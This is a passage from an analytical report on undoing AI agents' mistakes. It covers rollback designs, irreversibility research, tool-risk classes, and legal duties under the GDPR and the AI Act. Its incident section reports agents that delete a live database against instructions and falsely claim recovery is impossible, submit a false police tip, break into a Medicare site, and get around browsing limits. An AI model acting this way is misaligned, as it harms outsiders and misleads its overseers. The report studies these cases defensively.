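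RAC also has a dangerous default: when it can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is right for a tool that searches for hotels. But a tool that sends email may also lack a compensating action, because a sent email can't be undone, and treating it as harmless would leave the guests with the wrong date. A safer system would treat the tool as having side effects and stop to ask a person.

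STRATUS, another system that *POLAR* describes, combines undo with retrying. It works on faults in computer systems in small batches of actions, saving the state before each batch and keeping a stack of what it has done. After each batch, it measures how severe the fault is, and if the batch fails that test, an undo agent reverses it. This suits computer systems well because the severity of a fault is fairly easy to measure. The charity's agent has no comparable measure to detect that the guests have the wrong month.

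Another approach lets the agent request a rollback itself. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool whose only input is a written reason. The instructions suggest using it when recent actions repeat without progress, contradict what the agent has already verified or rest on an assumption it now thinks is wrong. The agent then returns to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong. Because the method depends on the agent recognising its mistake, it is better at getting the agent out of a dead end than at protecting other people when the agent is confident but wrong.

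Research on undoing an AI agent's actions is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep a memory over time, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. The 27 cover three kinds of rollback: correcting the agent's stored facts, compensating for a half-finished task, and, most rarely, undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment.

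In real workplaces, several agents may be acting at once, a complication that most of these designs avoid. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that undoing one agent's work may then require coordination with the others. If a second agent has moved another event into the hotel room that the first one cancelled, restoring the original booking would push that event out.

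### Avoiding irreversible actions in the first place

Researchers worked on this problem in simulated worlds well before agents could use a web browser. Their agents learned by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, an approach called reinforcement learning. If the reward depends only on reaching a goal, an agent has no reason to avoid breaking things on the way.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, in a paper they revised in 2019, added a penalty for closing off options. For every possible state of the world, their method compares how easily the agent can reach it now with how easily it could have done so if it had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss:

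penalty = average over all states of max(reachability after doing nothing − reachability now, 0)

Suppose a box can stand on any of 20 squares, and each square counts as either reachable or not. If the agent slides the box across open floor, it can push the box back, so the penalty is zero. If it pushes the box into a corner, the box is stuck there. The other 19 squares are no longer reachable, so the penalty is 19/20, or 0.95.

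Turner and colleagues (2020) measured how much the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals changed, instead of comparing states directly. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict which of two observations came first. If the order is easy to predict, the action between them is probably irreversible, since a broken vase never becomes whole again.

These methods were hard to apply to agents on the open internet, where no program can list the possible states or practise by trial and error on real hotels. More recent systems evaluate each tool call before the agent makes it. POLAR looks for a sequence of actions that would reverse the call and rejects the call if it is not reversible enough. However, it checks the sequence against the current state and does not simulate the full state that would follow the call.

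Waghmare and Sufi use fixed rules instead. They sort tools into five classes, each with a suggested policy, and have drafted labels for 536 real tools.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | The tool changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 |
| Restorable | The earlier state is on record, the user can restore it, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the user | 31 |
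| Compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| Irreversible | The tool discloses information, destroys something for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone | 115 |

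Unknown tools count as irreversible, the opposite of RAC's default. An agent can treat an edit as restorable if the software first confirms that it has saved the earlier version. But a backup cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are labeled irreversible. Only 49 are labeled restorable or compensable, so the techniques that most undo systems rely on would cover about 24% of the tools. These are counts of tools, not actions, and agents may use the reversible tools far more often.

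The labels are also uncertain. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 75 ratings matched the draft labels, 67 tools were rated less reversible and six were rated more reversible. This hints that the draft overstates how reversible the tools are, but it is the view of one co-author.

Asking for approval before every risky action also takes staff time. Waghmare and Sufi checked where their rules would have paused the agent in 2,158 recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 1,209 ordinary runs would have had 1,904 pauses, about 1.6 per run. An organisation that gave its agents 1,000 such tasks a day would get about 1,575 requests, which would take 13 hours to answer at half a minute each. Staff would probably start approving requests without reading them. Saving copies of files beforehand would have removed only one of the 1,904 pauses.

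Other runs contained planted instructions meant to make the agent do something harmful. The harmful action was identifiable in 29 of them, and the rules would have paused the agent before that action in all 29. A simpler rule, which requires the agent to ask before changing any data, would have paused it in 18. The rules would have caught the other 11 because they treat a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The address an agent requests can carry private information to whoever runs the site.

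### Whether agents recognise an irreversible action

Rules matter more because agents don't reliably stop on their own. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on cancellations, including tasks where the agent could check whether something else depended on the item it was about to cancel. Of 31 agents, 27 normally went ahead when the check came back clear. When the records showed a dependent item, 15 of those 27 went ahead in no more than a quarter of runs, and the other 12 did so more often.

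In another kind of task, two records matched the user's request. In 63% of the runs where the model Qwen3.5-27B cancelled one anyway, its final message mentioned the other match, after the cancellation had gone through. Such a message is better than none, since someone may be able to make a new booking, but the agent had the information it needed to ask first.

Other tests measure related skills. According to *From Evidence to Action* (2026), AgentAbstain measures whether agents hold back from irreversible actions when they should, including when the reason to hold back appears only partway through the task. Near-Miss measures whether an agent looked up the information that a policy requires before it changed anything. An agent that declines everything that looks drastic but makes small changes without checking could pass the first test and fail the second.

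### Who would run and pay for the undo button

A charity can restore its own files after an AI agent's mistake, but it cannot make a hotel cancel a booking the agent made. Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, therefore argue that society should build systems for undoing agents' actions, like those that let banks void fraudulent payments. These would include standard ways for users to request a reversal and the means to carry it out. For example, administrators of a channel where agents exchange messages could withdraw a malicious message before it hijacked more agents. Two users could also let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

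Businesses have reasons to resist letting customers' agents undo transactions. Demand is harder to predict if agents keep reversing orders, and somebody has to check each request. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could intervene where the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, as US law does by letting cardholders dispute fraudulent charges.

They also warn of moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else pays for their mistakes. If undoing an agent's actions were easy, developers might invest less in oversight and users might stop watching. Whoever runs the reversals would have to pay for the result. They suggest insurance, with users paying premiums and a share of each loss.

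The argument is plausible, but it supports charging for reversals rather than withholding them. In the workshop case, the guest with the useless train ticket made no mistake, so making reversals harder to get would mostly hurt someone who wasn't at fault. A £20 cancellation fee already gives the charity some reason to check its agent's work.

### Three incidents

Rollback worked in the best-known agent accident. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. By his account, it then told him that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and got his data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, which is a form of staging.

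The data survived because it was in a system that Replit controlled and because Lemkin acted quickly. He could still have lost the database if he had believed the agent's false statement. Information about whether an action can be undone should therefore come from the system that holds the backups, not from the agent.

Two incidents in 2026 involved outsiders. In one, on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing a test that required it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form, saying it might have information about a case. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

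Police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports that police complained the company had not informed them for months.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts this and similar cases into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that needed a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each government agency involved. It attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping, and says it is changing Claude's training.

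The other incident concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, the agency that had refunded the Robodebts, runs a website with Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the incident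 nine days after the email was sent.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its models' access to government websites and for its response.

### Information that has already left

In the Medicare case, Services Australia can delete the small test file that the agent created on the server and repair the flaw that let the agent in. It cannot take back the files that the agent read. OpenAI could delete its copies, but the agency would have to take the company's word for it, because only OpenAI could confirm the deletion.

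OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. If it had, the agency could have issued new passwords, but it couldn't have made patients' medical histories private again. Only preventing the access would have fully protected patients. Afterwards, they could have received only compensation.

Sending information to outsiders can cause trouble even if the information is worthless. The Philadelphia tip did no known harm because a spam filter stopped it. If it had got through, the police could have deleted the entry later, but by then a detective might have spent hours on it and a family might have got their hopes up about a new lead. A delay before sending would have worked better than any undo, provided that a person reviewed the form during that time.

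Software can spread further than a message because other computers may run it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real systems during security tests. In one, a software package was online for about an hour and 15 real systems ran it. Taking down a package stops new downloads, but the owners of machines that have already run it must clean them up themselves.

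Training agents to be careful with irreversible actions would not have prevented all of these cases. In four incidents that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers, the company had told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. An agent that treats its environment as a simulation has no reason to treat its actions there as permanent.

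### How late discovery defeats rollback

Lemkin noticed his missing database almost at once. The other incidents took much longer to come to light.

| Incident | Date | Developer found it | Victim learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version: access to an outside system | January 2026 | August 2026 | By 9 September 2026 |
| OpenAI agent: Medicare site | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 10 to 11 September 2026 |
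| Claude Haiku 4.5: Philadelphia tip | 18 July 2026 | Not published | 7 October 2026 |

Suppose a public agency keeps its snapshots for 30 days. In all three cases, it would have deleted the last good snapshot before anyone told the victim. Keeping snapshots longer would only partly help. If the agency's staff make 200 correct changes a day, restoring a snapshot an hour after an agent's mistake erases about eight of them, but restoring one after 83 days erases 16,600. By then the agency has to find the agent's change and correct it separately, which is much closer to the slow repairs that followed Robodebt than to restoring a snapshot.

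As in the seven cases, other people also act on the mistake in the meantime. In the workshop example, one guest had bought a ticket after a day. After two months, most of the guests might have bought one, and some would have turned up in March.

The developers could find these incidents because they had kept transcripts of what their agents did. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from security tests and found three incidents. It found the fourth only in August, while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. That incident was in a set of transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million and had Claude review those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

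That is a better record than the Post Office had of its branches' accounts, and the search took months instead of years. But the logs belonged to the developers, and the affected agencies could not search them. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days without knowing it came from an agent, because nothing marked it as an agent's work.

Smaller organisations that run agents on their own computers may keep no transcripts. Chan and colleagues note that no intermediary can monitor such agents, and that even a company that monitors its own agent may not see what it does to someone else's agent. They propose a system through which affected people and agents could report incidents, giving the responsible agent's identifier if it has one. Someone would have to filter out false reports, including any written by agents.

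## Making decisions about people reversible when AI agents take them

In the seven cases, authorities could usually restore what people had lost if they or a legislature controlled the record and no innocent person had come to rely on the mistake. Both conditions tend to stop holding over time. An organisation that lets AI agents make decisions about people can design its system so that they hold for longer, and the cases support six requirements for doing so.

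This section uses an invented example throughout, in which a city council has an AI agent recheck tenants' rent support. The agent reads bank statements, decides who received too much, demands the money back (£300 on average) and deducts it from later payments. It makes 2,500 of these decisions a day, and 50 are wrong because it counts transfers between tenants' own accounts as income.

### A record that leads from the fault to the victims

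For every decision, the agent should store the person, the facts it used, the version of the rule it applied, the result and everyone it told. Robodebt used one formula, but an agent's decisions depend on the AI model, the council's written instructions and the tools it could use that day, so the "rule version" has to include all three. Suppliers replace models and staff edit instructions, sometimes within weeks. If an edit on 3 March caused a fault, the council can use these records to list everyone the agent has decided about since. Without them, staff would have to go through the files one by one, as British officials did for underpaid pensions.

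The record needs the facts behind a decision even if the agent has written down its reasons. A language model can give a plausible reason that did not determine its answer, and it may answer differently when asked again. In this case, the facts are the lines of the bank statement that the agent counted as income. A short program could then search those lines for transfers between accounts with the same owner, without using the agent again.

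Staff also have to be able to find the records. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have policies for keeping data but often cannot prove that those policies cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The council could test this by picking an old rule version at random and timing how long it takes to list everyone it affected.

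### Slowing down the harmful step

The agent can send its demand immediately, but it should wait before taking money or passing the decision to anyone outside the council. Students in England lost university places because universities acted on the lowered grades within four days. A one-week wait would have prevented this.

A waiting period protects only people who know about it, so it should start when the tenant has opened the message or answered a call. An agent that can write 2,500 letters a day can also check which ones nobody opened and try to reach those tenants another way. If it still cannot reach someone, a member of staff should decide whether to go ahead.

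An appeal should stop the deductions until someone rules on it, as Holmes recommended for disputed benefit debts. Otherwise a tenant has to pay rent out of a reduced income while she waits, and may be evicted before she wins.

Appeals are also useful as a warning. If 3% of the council's victims appeal, 45 people will make the same complaint about the same rule version in the first month. The council should pause that version once successful appeals on one ground exceed the number it would expect from ordinary mistakes. Australian officials had such a warning in the tribunal rulings against income averaging.

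Limiting the size of each batch gives staff time to check a sample of decisions. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who checks 150 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. But the reviewer has to use a different method from the agent, such as asking the tenant what a payment was. Michigan's staff used the same averaged wages as the software, so they reproduced many of its errors.

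The limit should also go back to its starting level whenever the procedure changes. HMRC's Child Benefit pilot was a poor guide to the full rollout because after the pilot HMRC moved the payroll check.

### Telling third parties and setting money aside

When the council cancels a decision, it should tell everyone who received the original, such as a landlord, a debt collector or another agency's AI agent. The correction should carry the same reference number as the first message, so that a recipient's software can find whatever it did in response. The council shouldn't tell anyone else, because telling them that a fraud finding was cancelled would also reveal that there was one.

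Telling a landlord about a correction doesn't make them give back a flat, so notice is a weaker protection than waiting. Notice could still have mattered to the Dutch judges deciding on care placements.

The sixth requirement is money. The Robodebt and Michigan repairs each cost about twice what the authority had wrongly taken. At that ratio and a 2% error rate, the council would need to reserve £12 for each £300 demand. That is affordable, but the council won't know its error rate until someone finds the fault. Michigan reversed 85% of its fully automated findings. If the same share of the council's decisions were wrong, it would need £510 for each £300 it collected.

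A reserve therefore isn't enough for the worst cases. The council should also keep the money it collects in a separate account until the appeal period ends, so that it can at least make refunds. Michigan instead spent part of its penalty money on the state budget. A private company could go bankrupt, so it should have to buy insurance or post a bond.

### A model of late discovery

A simple model shows which of these measures matter most. The agent makes r wrong decisions a day, and someone finds the fault after T days. Each error has a constant chance k of becoming irreversible on any given day, for instance because the tenant loses her home. An error that is t days old is then still reversible with probability exp(−kt). Adding up all the errors made before discovery gives:

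expected irreversible errors = r × (T − (1 − exp(−kT))/k)

The total number of errors is r × T, and the subtracted part is the number still reversible. The example has r = 50. With k = 0.001, half of all errors would become irreversible within about 23 months. If the council finds the fault after 365 days, about 2,960 of its 18,250 errors are irreversible. If it finds the fault after 30 days, about 22 of 1,500 are.

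Finding the fault 12 times sooner therefore cuts irreversible errors by a factor of more than 130, because fewer errors occur and each has less time to do damage. The table applies some of the requirements to the same example.

| Change to the example | Irreversible errors, fault found after 30 days | Irreversible errors, fault found after 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 2,960 |
| No effect for the first 14 days | 6 | 2,750 |
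| A fifth as many decisions a day | 4 | 592 |
| 3% of victims appeal, which suspends the effect | 22 | 2,870 |
| Repair takes another year after discovery | 474 | 7,640 |

A two-week wait prevents nearly three-quarters of the irreversible errors if the council finds the fault within a month, but only 7% if it takes a year. Suspending the effect for people who appeal barely changes the total, so appeals help everyone else mainly by giving early warning. The last row assumes that the council stops the agent on discovery but reverses the errors only at the end of the following year. More errors become irreversible in that year than in the year before discovery, which should worry governments that spend years designing a redress scheme after finding the fault.

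The value of k is a guess. If it were ten times higher, discovery after 30 days would leave about 204 irreversible errors instead of 22. The chance that an error becomes irreversible is also unlikely to be constant or the same for everyone, since a tenant without savings may miss her rent in the first week while another can manage for a year. The model counts a £20 bank charge and an eviction as one error each. It also treats the discovery date as independent of the number of victims, although a fault that affects more people should usually be discovered sooner. Finally, the council may still be able to compensate people for errors that nobody can undo.

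### What EU data protection law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. The person must have safeguards, which normally include the right to have a human review the decision and to contest it.

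People also have a right to an explanation. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes a case in which an algorithm judged a woman too financially unreliable for a phone contract. When she asked why, the company cited trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company had to explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it had actually used.

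The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, said the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations come next, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

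Other parts of the GDPR come closer to a duty of repair. An organisation must take reasonable steps to correct inaccurate personal data without waiting for a request, and a false debt is presumably inaccurate data. It must also tell everyone it gave the data to about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This duty covers most of the fifth design requirement. But correcting a record doesn't refund any money. People can claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR, but they have to start the claim themselves and prove the damage.

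### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act puts stricter rules on "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The council's agent would count as high-risk. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops the system, from the deployer, which uses it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that human overseers can override or reverse an output and stop the system safely. The requirement covers the output but not its effects. An overseer who changes "owes £300" to "owes nothing" has complied even if the council has already deducted money from someone else under the same faulty instruction.

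The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system it has reason to think breaks the rules, and to inform the deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to suspend a system it has reason to think poses a risk, and to inform the provider and the regulator. Deployers must also tell people when they use such a system on them. So a provider has to tell the council that the agent was faulty, but neither the provider nor the council has to tell the tenants about the fault.

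Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is too short for most mass errors. If the council kept only the minimum and found its fault after a year, the logs for about 9,100 of the 18,250 wrong decisions would be gone.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then. Systems in use before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended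 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people affected by a high-risk system a right to a clear explanation of its role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, and the amendment did not postpone it. But the exemption for older systems, read literally, covers the whole Act except its outright bans, so operators of existing systems may not have to explain anything for years. Article 86 also gives no right to a correction. BEUC wants explanations to lead to a complaint to the regulator, which would help, but each person would still have to complain separately.

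Another gap is that the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Robodebt's formula would probably have fallen outside the Act.

Consumer organisations can sue on behalf of groups for breaches of the AI Act, and courts can then order redress for everyone in the group. But this applies to disputes between traders and consumers, so it would not normally cover someone whose benefits a public authority has cut. The EU's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would include a lab's own agents. It can order the operator to comply and to keep documents, and it can impose fines, but these go into the EU budget and not to the people harmed.

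### British and Australian rules, and the missing duty

The UK replaced its own version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations there have been able to let software take significant decisions on its own in most circumstances, with tighter limits where the decisions use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human review. The Act was not a response to Horizon, and it would have done little for the convicted managers, because humans made the decisions to prosecute them.

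From 10 December 2026, an amendment to Australia's Privacy Act will require organisations to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions in which software plays a substantial part, and the personal information it uses. In October 2024, Australia also replaced the tribunal that had rejected averaging. The new tribunal has a panel for cases that raise wider questions, which should make it harder for officials to treat such rulings as isolated. But a panel ruling doesn't reopen the cases of people who never appealed.

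None of the rules described here obliges an organisation that discovers a mass error to find everyone affected, cancel the decisions and return the money without waiting for claims. The closest precedent is the opt-out approach to British Steel pensions, and a general duty could work the same way. Once an organisation had good reason to believe that a version of its rules was faulty, it would have to suspend that version, list and inform the people affected, and refund them by a deadline. The duty would not wait for legal certainty, because Australia's employment department kept cancelling benefits while it waited for firmer legal advice.

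If organisations have a duty to act only once they know a decision was wrong, they have a reason not to look for errors. They would therefore also need a duty to check random samples of decisions, with a penalty for not doing so.

### Objections

The waiting period applies only when the agent takes something away. The council can still grant support immediately to people whom a delay would hurt, such as a tenant waiting for her first rent payment. Delaying debt collection also costs the council little. If it waits 14 days to collect on 2,450 correct demands for £300 each, it loses about £1,100 in interest at 4% a year.

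Delaying a decision to stop a regular payment can be expensive. If the agent found that 2,450 tenants were no longer entitled to £100 a week, a two-week delay would cost the council £490,000, some of which it might never recover. HMRC nevertheless accepted a month's delay after its Child Benefit error. Some decisions can't wait, such as freezing an account that a thief is emptying. In such a case the agent could freeze the account at once, provided the freeze ends automatically after a day or two unless a person confirms it.

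Detailed records create a privacy risk. The council's agent would store extracts from the bank statements of up to 900,000 people a year, and a thief could take them all in one breach. The council can reduce the risk by keeping only the lines that determined the result and by letting staff open them only for an appeal, a check or a repair. It should delete them when it can no longer enforce the decision, so if it wants the right to collect a debt for six years, it should keep the evidence for six years. An organisation that finds this too risky could shorten the period in which it can collect debts.

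The third requirement has a serious problem, because fraudsters could appeal every demand to postpone payment, and AI makes plausible appeals very easy to write. The council could suspend collection only once for each decision, deal first with appeals that repeat a rejected argument, and ask a court to freeze money that someone seems about to move. A suspended debt is still owed, so a cheat gains only time unless the money disappears in the meantime.

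Automatic refunds are harder to exploit than claims because the council works from its own payment records, where an outsider cannot invent an entry. The weak point is the bank details, so the council should return money to the account or benefit it took the money from, and check any change of account by phone.

The last objection is that people who can easily undo mistakes will take less care, a moral hazard that Chan and colleagues describe. This is plausible, but the seven cases offer little support for it. None of these authorities could easily undo its decisions, and that did not make them careful. Officials at several of them ignored warnings, partly because the errors harmed the victims rather than the officials. If the council pays for each repair from the budget of the department that runs the agent, and publishes how many decisions it reverses, the people who can prevent careless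 errors will have more reason to do so.
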